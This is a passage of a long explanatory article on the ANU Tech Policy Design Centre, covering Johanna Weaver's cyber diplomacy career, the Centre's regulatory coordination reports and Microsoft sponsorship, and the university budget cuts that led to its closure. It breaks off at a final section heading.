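# The ANU Tech Policy Design Centre under Johanna Weaver: founding, closure and successor

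## Who founded the Centre, and why?

The Tech Policy Design Centre was a research centre at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. It studied tech policy, meaning the laws, regulations and government decisions that shape how people build and use digital technology. ANU announced the Centre in September 2021 and put Johanna Weaver in charge. She had been Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the United Nations until that June. The university made the Centre permanent in February 2024 but cut its funding later that year, amid a budget deficit that Startup Daily, an Australian technology news site, put at $250 million. Weaver and two colleagues continued the work at the Tech Policy Design Institute, an independent non-profit they launched in January 2025.

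### From litigation to cyber diplomacy

Weaver started out as a commercial litigator and then became a diplomat. In a late-2023 podcast with the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, she joked that she had "bought back" her soul by joining the public service. She later left the diplomatic service and retrained in what she called strategic cyber policy, then returned to the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade because she felt unable to refuse the job of establishing Australia's cyber diplomacy practice.

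Cyber diplomacy was new almost everywhere when Tobias Feakin became Australia's first Ambassador for Cyber Affairs in 2017, and few countries had such a post. According to FST Media's *Johanna Weaver*, a conference-style profile from her earlier years in the department, Weaver was its Director of Cyber Policy and Feakin's senior policy adviser, and had a master's degree in law specialising in strategic cyber policy. She later led the department's Cyber Affairs Branch, according to Policy Forum's *Johanna Weaver*. The programme for *Women in Cyber* (2021), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, credited her with leading a fivefold expansion of the cyber diplomacy team, though speakers usually supply such notes themselves.

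By September 2019 Weaver was representing Australia at the UN, where she delivered the *National Statement to the Open Ended Working Group* as "Special Adviser to Australia's Ambassador for Cyber Affairs" (Weaver, 2019). She still held that title in May 2021. Later biographies call her Australia's "independent expert and lead negotiator". The word "independent" may mislead, because Australia put her forward as its expert in one UN group, where the official list of members shows her departmental post beside her name, and she headed the national delegation in another.

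### Two negotiations on the same subject

UN members had been discussing state conduct online since 1998, and small groups of government-nominated experts made much of the progress. At an ANU seminar, Weaver and other members of the Australian delegation named 2013 as the breakthrough (Dooley 2021, *Event Re-Cap*). In that year a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), under an Australian chair, agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 group added eleven voluntary norms, including one against states using digital means to damage each other's critical infrastructure. In an interview for GovInsider's *Who decides on responsible state behaviour online?*, Weaver described a framework in four parts: international law, the eleven norms, measures to build confidence between states, and help for countries that lack the skills or money to protect themselves.

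The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace*, a legal analysis from 2021, traces the failure to disputes over self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take in response) and international humanitarian law (the rules on how parties may fight a war). Russia, China, Cuba and several others objected to any mention of humanitarian law. Cuba argued that mentioning it would legitimise military action by digital means. This objection was enough to block the report, though lawyers tend to find the argument weak, since rules that limit a weapon do not authorise anyone to go to war with it.

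Governments then disagreed about which states should take part. The United States led the push for a sixth GGE, and Russia for an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) open to all 193 member states. The General Assembly created both in 2018. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil chaired the GGE, which had experts from 25 states, including Australia and all five permanent members of the Security Council. Jürg Lauber of Switzerland chaired the OEWG.

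Weaver worked in both groups. In an interview for EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating Cyber Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, she said they were complementary because the OEWG gave every country a direct say in the rules, while the smaller GGE could discuss sensitive topics in depth. Australia had proposed a division of labour at the outset. In her 2019 statement, Weaver suggested that the OEWG ask all states what they were already doing and where they needed help, and that the GGE write guidance on carrying out what states had already agreed. She thought countries lacked practical instruction more than they lacked principles.

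Both groups worked by consensus, so a single objector could block a report, as had become clear in 2017. For the OEWG, the General Assembly had written this requirement into the founding resolution. Consensus is slow, but the norms are voluntary, so each state's agreement matters. Some people ask what good the rules are if states break them. Weaver answered in the 2023 podcast that other governments can call out a breach only if the offender agreed to the rule.

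In the last weeks of the OEWG, Russia responded to Lauber's "Zero Draft" of the report with a whole alternative text. Weaver (2021), in *Australia's statement on the OEWG Zero Draft*, told the meeting that Australia could also write its own version, but that "this is not Australia's process, any more than it is Russia's process". She called many of the Russian comments deliberately divisive and warned that Australia's cooperation in the next working group would depend partly on Russia's good faith in this one. Several delegations disliked the draft's long account of who had argued what. Australia preferred to keep that section, but Weaver offered to give it up if the group would otherwise run out of time.

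The member states adopted their text on 12 March 2021, in much the form Weaver had been willing to accept. The agreed part of the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021) consists mostly of conclusions and recommendations. The states reaffirmed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to their use of digital technology. They singled out hospitals and other medical services for protection, encouraged one another to name national points of contact, and asked for further study of how the law applies. Lauber summarised the debate in a separate, non-binding document, which he issued on his own responsibility.

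Humanitarian law appears only in that summary. Digital Watch's *The OEWG publishes Final Draft report* had already noted its absence from the last draft. Recognition therefore depended on the smaller group, which finished on 28 May. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), the experts "noted that international humanitarian law applies only in situations of armed conflict". This sentence recognises the law indirectly, by stating a limit on when it applies. The experts also recalled the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction (the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones), and asked for more study of how and when these apply. They added that recalling the principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict", which directly addresses Cuba's old objection.

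Just Security called this the report's one major substantive step forward. The legal change was modest, because the 2015 group had already listed the four principles without naming the law they come from. Weaver has since said that Russia, China and every other country have agreed that "these rules apply". She is right about international law in general, because all member states joined the consensus in March. But the explicit reference to humanitarian law came from the group of 25, not from the negotiation open to all states.

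Weaver has said she is especially proud of Australia's role in "helping to secure" the recognition. That wording seems accurate, though Australia's exact contribution is hard to establish because a consensus report does not record who argued for what. Australia had certainly done preparatory work. It made its legal position public before the OEWG began, and in 2020 it submitted case studies on how the law would apply to particular cyber operations. In a 2022 submission to the United Nations, it welcomed the GGE's conclusion on humanitarian law. But the American expert gave credit by name to her Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose governments were the ones that had to change their positions.

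Australia's influence is easier to see in a more modest proposal, which it led with Mexico, for a national survey. Each government would report how far it had carried out the UN recommendations and what obstacles it faced. The OEWG recommended the survey in March, and the GGE encouraged states to use it in May.

The talks continued after Weaver left. States moved from discussing whether international law applies to discussing how its particular rules apply, according to *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

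### The argument for a centre

In a late-2021 interview with auDA, which administers Australia's .au internet domain, Weaver explained why she wanted a new kind of institution. As a negotiator she had met senior people from governments and companies all over the world, and she came to believe that every country, large or small, was struggling with the effects of technology on society, security and prosperity. Regulators, she thought, could not keep up with innovation, and people were harmed as a result. She concluded that governments had to change how they design and implement tech policy, and she described the Centre as the place to work out how.

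Part of this reasoning predates her UN work. Towards the end of her first diplomatic posting, Weaver read *Code 2.0* by the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. She took from it his plea for everyone to understand that technology is "plastic", meaning that people can rebuild it to work in other ways, and she found this liberating. If engineers could have built a product differently, a government does not have to accept its effects on privacy or public debate, and a person with no technical training has some standing to ask for a different product. Her examples were social media that builds meaningful connections instead of amplifying division, and online shops that let customers control what data the seller collects.

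Weaver was also critical of rules that governments had made in a hurry. She told auDA that she did not blame people who hear "regulation" and think of red tape, given the "knee-jerk" policies then appearing around the world. Her remedy was to "mature the tech policy ecosystem", by which she meant making everyone involved in the process more competent, from politicians and public servants to industry and civil society. She believed the internet was too important for any one of those groups to control.

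This explains why the Centre's name includes the word "Design". In the podcast with the United States Studies Centre two years later, Weaver said she had chosen it because the Centre was "not here to admire the problem" but to work out solutions jointly with the people affected. She also explained more fully why she thought technology turns out badly when nobody intervenes. In her view, the market rewards whoever gets there first, so a company has little reason to spend time building in privacy or security. Her argument implies that policy should change the incentives, which is a more specific claim than that the law is slow.

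Weaver drew on her own wide experience, but she offered no measure of the lag and no example of a better design process closing it. It is also not obvious that poor design is the main cause of delay. The 2017 group at the UN failed because governments disagreed about the law, and a better-organised procedure would probably not have saved it. But the open working group, which was a new format, gave her some reason to think that the way people organise a negotiation affects what they can agree. She had called it an experiment and said that the proof would be a consensus report, and the member states produced one three weeks later. In 2021, it was untested whether the same was true of national legislation.

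### The announcement

Brian Schmidt, ANU's Vice-Chancellor, announced the Centre to staff and students on 10 September 2021. His regular message, ANU's *VC's update* (2021), called it "a new ANU initiative" and named Weaver as its leader. Schmidt said the Centre was needed because society depended on the digital world, and that dependence had grown sharply as the pandemic moved work and study online. He warned that getting technology policy wrong could lead to the kind of dystopia found in science fiction. Weaver was already contacting people across the university, he wrote, because the subject needed input from nearly every part of it.

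InnovationAus' *Former diplomat to head ANU tech policy centre* covers the formal announcement, where Julie Bishop, the university's Chancellor and a former Australian foreign minister, presented the Centre as an example of ANU taking national leadership. Weaver spoke about issues beyond her own specialism. She said much of the Australian conversation had been about which states might be hacking the country, which was "just one of many" challenges. She mentioned two others then in the news: the use of COVID check-in data in criminal investigations and technology-facilitated abuse of women. She also wanted people to discuss the Australian tech industry's economic contribution and what technology could do in education, health, agriculture and mining.

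ANU gave the Centre four themes: people, power, democracy and data. They covered who owns data and who may use it, how to deal with the growing influence of large technology companies, how to protect rights and safety online, and how to limit the damage that misinformation and foreign interference do to democracy.

The Centre was to partner with other parts of ANU for expertise: the National Security College, the School of Cybernetics, the 3A Institute, the School of Regulation and Global Governance, and the colleges of Law, of Engineering and Computer Science, and of Asia and the Pacific. iTnews' *ANU to set up a tech policy design centre* reported that the university planned to house the Centre in the Birch building on campus and had not set an opening date. Neither Schmidt's message nor the two press reports mentioned a budget.

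ANU created the Centre, and Weaver was its founding director and wrote its public rationale. It is unclear from their statements at the time whether ANU or Weaver first proposed it.

### September 2021 or September 2022?

ANU later gave a different starting date. ANU (2024) announced on 7 February 2024 that the Centre would become permanent, and the full version of the release, ANU Reporter's *ANU invests in national tech policy capability*, dated the start of the pilot to September 2022. The journalist Brandon How gave the same month in *Tech Policy Design Centre proves its worth to ANU*, but he probably took it from the release, which he covered the day it came out. His outlet, InnovationAus, had reported the Centre's launch in 2021.

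The Centre cannot have begun on the later date. Schmidt announced it a year earlier, and by the end of 2021 Weaver was giving interviews as its director, with a podcast due in mid-December. ANU's *Major report calls for new tech regulation model* (2022) confirms that the Centre's first report came out on 12 May 2022, four months before the supposed start of the pilot. In coverage of the successor's launch, Startup Daily gives 2021 as the founding year, and Information Age's *Government and tech leaders back new think tank* refers to three years of incubation at ANU, which fits a start in late 2021 much better than one in late 2022.

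The September 2022 date seems most likely to be a slip, since the month is right and only the year is wrong. Something else may have happened then, such as a formal approval or the start of a funding period, but ANU mentioned no such step in the release, where it described the Centre as "established initially" as a pilot. The evidence supports September 2021 as the founding date, which makes the pilot nearly two and a half years long.

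## What did the Centre do in its pilot years?

The Centre devoted most of its pilot to studying which parts of the Australian government should regulate technology and how they could avoid working against each other. It published its answer in two reports, in May 2022 and February 2023. A Senate committee took up part of that answer in late 2023, but government senators doubted it was needed. The Centre also created a database of tech laws, a guide to policymaking, a parliamentary group and a podcast.

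### A small team with outside sponsors

ANU called the Centre a "strategic initiative" in these years. Giggacher used the phrase in a university news item without defining it, but the Centre seems to have had a less formal place in the university than an ordinary academic unit. The ANU College of Law became its "institutional home" only in February 2024, according to ANU Reporter, although the Centre had moved from the Birch building to the College's address at least a year earlier.

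The Centre worked project by project, finding sponsors or partners for each one. Microsoft sponsored the first report, and ANU and Microsoft supported the second. An industry association and a government taskforce partnered with the Centre on the policymaking guide.

The team was small. Each report names seven people, though the credits do not show who worked full-time. Sarah O'Connor wrote both reports with Weaver, first as a research assistant and then as a research fellow. The 2022 report also credits Harry Rolf, Claire Irvine, Mitchell Henson, Tanvi Nair and Ben Gowdie for their support. The 2023 report names Rolf and Nair again, along with Lucy Ryrie, Christabel Gonsalves and Huon Curtis. The Centre relied on academics and think-tank researchers abroad for the international part of the first report.

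### Who should regulate technology?

In *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem*, Weaver and O'Connor (2022) compared regulators to the gardeners of a community garden, which becomes staid and formal with too much control and a jungle with too little. Politicians and policymakers are the landscape architects, who set the boundaries and supply the tools. Weaver and O'Connor used the metaphor to argue that a regulator should keep the whole system healthy instead of trying to control the tech sector.

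They defined that system broadly, to include investors, repairers, ordinary users and the regulators themselves, as well as the large social media and search companies usually meant by "Big Tech". This definition affects the result, because the wider the system, the less plausible it is that one regulator could handle all of it.

For evidence, the Centre interviewed 32 senior people from 27 organisations and agreed not to attribute their remarks. They came from the competition, privacy, communications and online safety regulators, from the Treasury and the Prime Minister's department, and from companies including Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Critics of the industry, such as the campaign group Reset Australia, also took part. Outside specialists wrote overviews of 13 foreign jurisdictions, including China, the European Union, Fiji and California, for a total of 14 with Australia.

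The Tech Policy Design Centre's *Submission to Digital Platforms* (2023), a letter to the Treasury, lists the four options that interviewees considered. Australia could create a stand-alone "super tech regulator", improve the skills of its existing regulators, combine the two, or try a model that nobody had yet considered.

None of the interviewees wanted a super-regulator, and none of the 14 jurisdictions had one. Interviewees preferred to give existing regulators more money and make them more transparent and accountable. They agreed that a regulator needs to understand how technology companies make money and must at least have access to independent technical advice. When a new technology calls for new legal powers, some would give those powers to a new specialist regulator and others to an existing one.

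The unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because a single regulator for all technology is an extreme proposal and many of the interviewees worked for agencies that would lose powers to it or companies that would have to answer to it. The Parliament of Australia's *The way forward*, the closing chapter of a Senate committee's 2023 report on digital platforms, includes some people who did want something new. The Law Institute of Victoria proposed a new authority, or a joint team from existing regulators, to oversee the largest technology companies. Rupert Taylor-Price, who runs a cloud computing company, said that people know which regulator to approach with a complaint about a bank or an airline, and asked where they should take one about a technology platform. Both had large companies in mind, and a regulator for those would be narrower and more workable than one for everything digital.

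In *Regulation*, How reported a different worry raised at the launch event. Rod Sims, a former chair of the competition regulator, warned technology companies that insisting they are special might invite rules written specifically for them. Weaver replied that technology is unique only in the way that construction or finance is. She said regulators had spent decades learning how those sectors work and were just beginning to learn about technology.

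### The seven-body model

Interviewees had also asked for political leadership and better coordination. Weaver and O'Connor responded with a provisional structure of seven bodies. A Cabinet committee under the Prime Minister would set priorities and make decisions. Below it, the heads of departments and regulators would meet quarterly in a council, and their deputies would meet monthly on two boards, one for policy officials and one for regulators. A forum of 25 people from industry, civil society and consumer groups would give advice, and a panel of experts would be on call. A secretariat under a full-time independent chair would support the other bodies.

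Only the Cabinet committee could make decisions, and every department and regulator would keep its existing powers. If coordination did not improve matters, the government could still merge regulators later.

Much of this came from existing proposals. The council resembled Australia's Council of Financial Regulators, in which the central bank, the Treasury and two financial regulators share information. Earlier in 2022, while Labor was in opposition, its members on a parliamentary committee had asked for a technology version. The secretariat would also write reports on difficult subjects at the government's request. This idea drew on *Bridging distances in approach*, in which Bennett Moses (2013) compared Australia's law reform commissions with the technology assessment bodies common in Europe and asked what each could learn from the other.

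The law firm Gilbert + Tobin introduced its account of the chart with "it's complicated", but thought the complexity made sense because digital technology now affects every part of government.

The Centre launched the report nine days before a federal election. Weaver hoped to consult quickly and have the model ready for whoever won.

### The revised model

The consultation lasted until the following February. The Centre approached about fifty organisations, most of them companies, industry associations and government bodies, and held discussions with think tanks in Ireland, Britain and Singapore. It first asked them how to simplify the model.

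*Cultivating Coordination* (Weaver and O'Connor, 2023) also argued that officials often solve one problem but create another because they take too narrow a view. It said Australia's 2018 encryption law, which aimed to help security agencies, had hurt Australian businesses and undermined human rights. It also said officials duplicate each other's work. For example, the government had brought forward new penalties for privacy breaches while a review of the whole Privacy Act was still going on. Despite all this activity, the paper argued, some harmful uses of technology, such as certain kinds of facial recognition, remained poorly regulated.

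The revised version kept most of the original functions but moved them closer to the existing machinery of government.

| Function | May 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Cabinet committee with power to decide | Meeting of ministers before proposals go to Cabinet |
| Senior officials and regulators together | Coordination council with an independent chair | Tech Policy Council, chaired by the head of the Prime Minister's department |
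| Policy officials alone | Tech Policy Board | No separate body |
| Regulators alone | Tech Regulation Board | Tech Regulators Forum |
| Support | Secretariat | Tech Policy Coordination Office |
| Outside groups | Forum of 25 appointed members | Public forums on particular subjects |
| Individual experts | Advisory panel | Open directory |
| List of current proposals | A task for the secretariat | Public register |

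The model has three main layers. Ministers would meet monthly, or as needed, under the Prime Minister. The Tech Policy Council would bring together senior officials and regulators quarterly to consider new proposals, but it would stay out of enforcement to protect the regulators' independence. The Tech Regulators Forum would expand the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), in which the competition, communications, privacy and online safety regulators already cooperated. Two financial regulators would join, and the forum would cover technology in general rather than only digital platforms. The Office would support all three layers and run the register, the public forums and the directory.

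In early 2023 the government was planning reforms to digital identity (systems that let people prove who they are online), privacy and cyber security. The three affect one another, since an identity system holds personal data that somebody may try to steal. But Weaver pointed out in a release from ANU Reporter that each had its own minister, department and approval process.

Under the model, the responsible department would first enter its identity proposal in the register, where officials would see any privacy consultation planned for the same weeks. Companies and campaigners could find the proposal there and discuss it in a public forum while the design could still change. The Council would then look for effects in other fields (the paper's example is online health services) and hear from regulators whether they could enforce the rules. Next, the ministers responsible for identity, privacy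 and cyber security would compare their plans, and officials would schedule the related proposals for the same Cabinet meeting. After the law passed, the regulators would use their forum to avoid making conflicting demands of the same businesses.

This would usefully reveal conflicts earlier, but it would give nobody a new power to settle them. Cabinet would still do that, and a minister in a hurry could still go ahead.

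Weaver and O'Connor called the model "largely cost-neutral". It would need new money only for a deputy secretary to run the Office. Other departments and regulators would lend it staff for two years at a time, keep paying them, and split its operating costs equally. That money would come out of existing budgets, and each agency would have to give up people for work that mainly benefits the others.

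There is also little evidence that such arrangements work. The authors wrote that other countries were getting positive results, but their comparison of foreign precedents describes each body's mandate, membership and resources without measuring whether policy improved. Some of the precedents no longer existed, including the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Bennett Moses had noted was defunded by Congress to cut costs.

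### Microsoft's part in the research

Microsoft sponsored the first report and gave more than one interview for it. Belinda Dennett, the company's director of corporate affairs, was one of the peer reviewers and spoke at the launch. ANU quoted her as saying that Microsoft wanted "to drive an important conversation" about the right model. For the second report, Microsoft was both a funder and one of the organisations the Centre consulted.

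The Centre disclosed Microsoft's support in both reports, which also state that the Centre keeps "full independence" over its research and has the final say on its recommendations. ANU's ethics committee approved the research. Neither report gives the amount Microsoft paid.

There is some reason to think that the company did not dictate the result. Weaver and O'Connor quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had asked a month before the launch whether a "Digital Regulatory Commission" might be better than piecemeal changes to the law, but the Centre recommended nothing of the kind. Still, a model meant to give companies more regular access to officials and fewer overlapping rules suits a large technology company. A sponsor can also influence research by choosing which questions to pay for, and an independence statement does not rule that out.

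### How far did the model influence government?

The Centre made a submission to a Senate inquiry into the influence of international digital platforms. The Senate commissioned the inquiry in September 2022, and the committee tabled its final report on 30 November 2023, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Influence of international digital platforms*. The Centre also joined Digital Rights Watch, the Australia Institute and others in asking for a permanent parliamentary committee on digital affairs.

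The senators described the three layers of the coordination model in their final chapter. Two other submitters had supported the model. BSA, a software industry association, liked the larger role for industry and technical experts. auDA, the internet domain administrator, liked that no minister or agency would have to change its mandate. The committee agreed that regulation was fragmented, and its first recommendation was a "digital platforms coordination body" that would leave the day-to-day work of the four DP-REG regulators alone.

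The committee wanted one body for digital platforms, whereas the Centre had proposed a set of linked bodies for all of tech policy. The committee also doubted the main finding of the Centre's interviews, that better-skilled regulators would be enough. It wanted the new body to go beyond coordination and develop a framework for regulating the risks of algorithms. It did not recommend the permanent parliamentary committee. The Centre probably helped to put coordination on the agenda, but several industry groups were also asking for it.

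The recommendation also came from a committee chaired by an opposition senator, Andrew Bragg, on which the governing Labor Party had only two members. In their *Government Senators' additional comments*, the two Labor senators argued that DP-REG already coordinated the regulators and that it was "unclear" what another body would add. They also asked how a new body could work without compromising the regulators' legal independence, though they accepted that more collaboration might have merit.

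Their answer does not fully address the Centre's argument, because DP-REG consists only of regulators, and much of the trouble Weaver and O'Connor described starts earlier, when separate departments write the rules. Labor members had made a similar complaint in opposition, in the same passage that proposed a council of technology regulators. But the disagreement is partly about priorities. The two senators listed the higher privacy penalties among the government's achievements and noted that Parliament had passed them before the Privacy Act review was complete. Weaver and O'Connor had used the same measure as an example of duplication. The government was under pressure after large data breaches and may have thought it sensible to act early.

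These comments came from the senators and were not a formal government response. iTnews' *Gov to stick to current plan on regulating 'big tech'* reported that the government was unlikely to carry out the committee's proposals. The government preferred to work from the competition regulator's inquiry and accepted the regulator's four recommendations in principle, as the Australia Institute noted when it welcomed the decision. The four recommendations mostly concern unfair trading, consumer protection and competition.

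There is no sign that the government set up the ministers' meeting, the Council or the Office. DP-REG existed, but its members had founded it in March 2022, two months before the Centre's first report. In April 2024 Bennett Moses, who had reviewed the second report, sent both reports to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into artificial intelligence.

### The Atlas, the Design Kit and public debate

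The Centre set out to foster "mature public debate" as well as to do research, according to *ANU Tech Policy Design Centre*, a directory entry from CSIRO, the national science agency. Its largest public resource was the Tech Policy Atlas, a free online collection of laws and policy documents, sortable by country, subject and type. It covered 36 countries and had more than 2,000 entries, according to the launch release, published in Eco Voice as *Tech Policy Design Centre Launches Mission to Map the World's Technology Policy*. Weaver said one of the hardest parts of such research is knowing which government website to visit, so the Atlas linked to original documents and kept archived copies. Anyone could submit entries, which the Centre's staff checked.

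ANU Reporter's *World leading atlas puts global tech policy on the map* describes the Atlas's expansion to 72 jurisdictions, including every country in the Indo-Pacific, and more than 5,000 records. ANU later called its own Atlas the most comprehensive open-source collection in the world. The university's releases contain no figures on how many people used it.

The fate of the Tech Policy Design Kit is less certain. The Centre planned it with the Tech Council of Australia, which represents the industry, and the Digital Technology Taskforce in the Prime Minister's department. Riley's *Tech Policy Design Kit gets a workshop test run* reported in mid-2022 that the Centre had shown a trial version to senior officials and company leaders. It had three modules: principles for good tech policy, a guide to the policy process, and plain-language explanations of subjects such as quantum computing and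 semiconductors. Weaver said that companies often joined discussions too late to change more than the details, while officials struggled to find out how a technology worked. She particularly wanted to help smaller Australian firms, which cannot afford lobbyists.

The Centre promised to publish all the modules by the end of July 2022. It was also preparing a guide to who does what in government and another to how technology companies raise money. It is unclear whether the Centre ever published the finished kit. ANU's 2024 list of the pilot's highlights included the Atlas, both reports, the parliamentary group and the podcast, but not the kit.

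The Parliamentary Friends of Tech Policy, an informal group with no legislative power, has left little public record beyond its launch. It is easy to confuse with the Parliamentary Friendship Group on Tech and Innovation, a cross-party group that Startup Daily (2023) covered in October of that year. The Tech Council welcomed the friendship group, but nothing connects that group to the Centre.

Weaver first announced her podcast for the Centre as *Talking Tech Policy*, but it became *Tech Mirror*. In its description, she returned to Lessig's idea of technology as "plastic". She argued that reshaping technology is not just a technical matter and that more people should take part, as they do in health policy. The podcast outlasted the Centre, and the Tech Policy Design Institute was still releasing episodes in 2026.

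## Why did ANU make the Centre permanent and then close it within a year?

On 7 February 2024 ANU declared the Centre permanent, placed it in the College of Law and agreed to underwrite it. The Centre had closed by the end of the year. ANU was trying to cut its costs sharply, and the Centre apparently had no secure budget despite its permanent status. It probably depended on a discretionary fund that the new vice-chancellor was abolishing.

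### A larger role

Weaver said ANU made the Centre permanent because government, industry and civil society wanted more help with tech policy than a pilot could give them. How reported that the Centre needed support to meet "overwhelming demand". In the ANU Reporter announcement, Weaver said many Australians had realised that technology was ahead of the law, either by experimenting with ChatGPT or by dealing with the data breaches at the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. The announcement included no figures for the demand.

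The Centre now planned to move from separate projects to continuing programmes, and it made two senior appointments, Zoe Jay Hawkins for policy design and Simon Paul McAllister for education design. This made the Centre more ambitious but also increased its financial risk, because a programme with permanent staff needs money every year and can't wait for a sponsor as a project can. Some outside income continued. The entry for *Tech Futures 2024* in ANU's research database records an event that the Centre organised with auDA under a services agreement running from January to December 2024, but does not give the agreement's value.

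A new Independent Advisory Board met for the first time on the day of the announcement. It had nine members:

| Sector | Members |
|---|---|
| Government, current and former | Julie Inman Grant, eSafety Commissioner; Elanor Huntington, an executive director at CSIRO; Tobias Feakin, former cyber ambassador |
| Industry, current and former | David Masters, head of policy at the software company Atlassian; Kate Pounder, former chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia |
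| Civil society | Brett Solomon, executive director of the digital rights group Access Now |
| ANU | Anthony Connolly, dean of the College of Law; Rory Medcalf, head of the National Security College; Rod Sims, professor at the Crawford School of Public Policy and former competition regulator |

The board was well connected, and Weaver had once worked for Feakin. Calling the board "independent" needs some qualification, since a third of its members worked for ANU and one of them ran the college that housed the Centre. The board was also advisory, so it could vouch for the Centre's work but had no evident say over its funding.

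### The planned courses

ANU promised Australia's first dedicated tech policy curriculum. Weaver told the website Women Love Tech that most people in the field had come to it indirectly, through law, policy or something quite different, because there was nowhere in Australia to study it. She planned four professional development modules in 2024 and four more in 2025, and hoped they might grow into short accredited courses or a master's degree.

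Weaver had three groups of students in mind: public servants in Canberra, people who handle government relations for large technology companies, and the technologists who build the products. She wanted them to learn together so they would develop a common language. Each course would include an exercise on a current issue, in which students might, for example, play the part of government or industry in a dispute over misinformation policy. She did not think a classroom could keep up with new regulations, so the courses would focus on methods that students could apply to the next technology.

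A pilot course was due to begin in April 2024, once experts from industry and government had finished designing it. On 22 March, the Centre was still asking listeners to fill in a survey to help shape the curriculum, in the Tech Mirror podcast episode *TPDC's Brand New Education Program!* (2024). There is no record that the pilot ran in April, or that the Centre taught any of the four modules later in the year. The following January, the head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional association, told Information Age that he looked forward to supporting the "building" of professional development courses at the successor institute, which suggests that much of the work remained to be done.

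### A budget that depended on growth

ANU committed to the Centre while following an optimistic financial plan. The university's governing body, its Council, had approved the plan in late 2023. It allowed for a deficit of about $60 million in 2024 and a return to surplus in 2026. *ANU axes 50 jobs in pursuit of $250m cost cut* reported that the chief financial officer, Michael Lonergan, told staff the plan assumed revenue would grow by five per cent a year and spending by only two per cent. Since 2021, revenue had grown by about three per cent a year and spending by more than ten per cent.

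Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist and former Intel executive, had taken over from Schmidt as vice-chancellor in January 2024. According to Capital Brief's *Inside the ANU's baffling financial nightmare*, she knew ANU's finances were precarious. It is unclear whether she or Schmidt approved the Centre's permanent status. The announcement quoted Weaver and the dean of law, but not Bell.

The plan failed within months. Bell explained why in *Permanent Cost Base Reduction Plans* (2024), a paper for the ANU Council dated 23 September, which the university later released under freedom of information law. Student numbers had fallen short in both semesters, staff numbers had grown early in the year, and the university had found liabilities it had not counted before. The forecast deficit for 2024 had risen to about $202 million. The federal government was also introducing caps on international students,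 so ANU could not expect to recover by enrolling more of them. Lonergan told staff that the university could not solve the problem by borrowing either.

Bell announced the response, Renew ANU, on 3 October. In ANU's *VC's staff update* (2024), she said the Council had told management to cut recurring costs by $250 million over 15 months. Of this, $100 million would come from salaries and $150 million from other spending. She wrote that the university would be smaller: "We will do less but we will do it better." The first proposals put 50 jobs at risk, at least 12 of them academic.

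The $250 million was a savings target, although Capital Brief and Startup Daily both described it as the size of the deficit. ANU explained the calculation in *FAQs*, its answers to staff questions about Renew ANU. It started with the $202 million forecast, added two pay rises and other cost increases due in 2025, allowed for the effect of the student caps, and aimed to end with a small surplus.

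Bell also had a reason to prefer ending activities to trimming them. ANU had shed about 465 full-time positions in 2020 and 2021, mostly through voluntary departures and natural turnover, but staff numbers later rose to a record high. In her paper to the Council, she attributed this growth partly to the university's failure to reconsider what it should be doing.

### Did ANU need to cut so much?

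Lachlan Clohesy, who led the local branch of the university staff union, blamed both the government and the vice-chancellor. He told How that uncertainty over the student caps had damaged ANU's finances and asked the government to help cover the shortfall. He also complained of poor consultation and a perception of "arbitrary decision making" by Bell, citing earlier measures such as the closure of campus childcare centres.

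A year later, in *Cooking the books at the ANU* (2025), the think tank The Australia Institute disputed how ANU had calculated its deficit and questioned whether the cuts were necessary. It asked, for example, what the university's investment returns were for if not day-to-day operations. ANU had also removed $16 million in philanthropic funding from the audited result, and the think tank asked whether this money was new donations or the return on earlier ones.

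ANU's finances looked very different depending on the measure used. For 2023, it reported both a net surplus of $146.6 million and an operating deficit of $132 million. The surplus was lifted by insurance payouts and other one-off gains, which cannot fund salaries every year. Leaving out all investment income, however, makes a university with large investments look poorer than it is. ANU's trend was poor on its preferred measure, but that measure does not establish how much it had to save or how quickly.

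The 2024 result was also better than the forecast. In a later vice-chancellor's report, ANU put the deficit at $140 million and credited its staff with reducing expenditure. *What is ANU?*, an October 2025 explainer from The Point, gives the underlying figure as $142.5 million. The deficit was still more than twice what ANU had originally budgeted for, so there was a real problem even if Bell's forecast had overstated it.

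None of this explains why ANU chose to close the Centre in particular. The university's published reasons concern its overall finances, and there is no public assessment of the Centre's work or of how much money closing it would save.

### The money behind the Centre

The Centre's budget is not on record, so identifying who funded it takes some inference. The best evidence is Brookes's report for InnovationAus, *Funding cuts rip through ANU innovation initiatives*. Brookes wrote that $55 million in cuts to innovation funding had already "claimed" the Centre and a programme to improve health and medical research, and now threatened the university's Mathematical Data Science Centre. The $55 million was cut from what he called ANU's "longstanding discretionary funding for cutting-edge projects".

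This was very probably the Vice-Chancellor's Strategic Fund. Bell's paper to the Council mentions an investment of more than $29 million from that fund in the College of Health and Medicine, which sounds like the health programme in Brookes's report. ANU also listed the Centre on its website as a "strategic research initiative", a term it used for projects that brought several disciplines to one problem. The Centre may also have received some money from the College of Law. But if the college had been covering most of the cost from its regular budget, cuts to innovation funding would not have been enough to close the Centre.

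Bell was already dismantling the fund when she wrote to the Council in September. She listed its abolition among measures to correct an "immature finance culture". She reported that management had reviewed the commitments for 2023 and 2024, and had evaluated those for 2025 "and where possible, ended" them. She asked the Council to approve changes to the colleges, but did not ask it to vote on the fund. In the plan it issued to staff in November, ANU (2024) wrote more gently that it was "reviewing and phasing out" the fund.

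ANU may have decided against the Centre before it announced Renew ANU, but the available documents do not date the decision or explain how management chose which commitments to end. Losing the fund did not have to mean closure, because Brookes reported that some projects had moved to other sources of money. The Data Science Centre had spent months discussing its own funding.

### What "permanent" was worth

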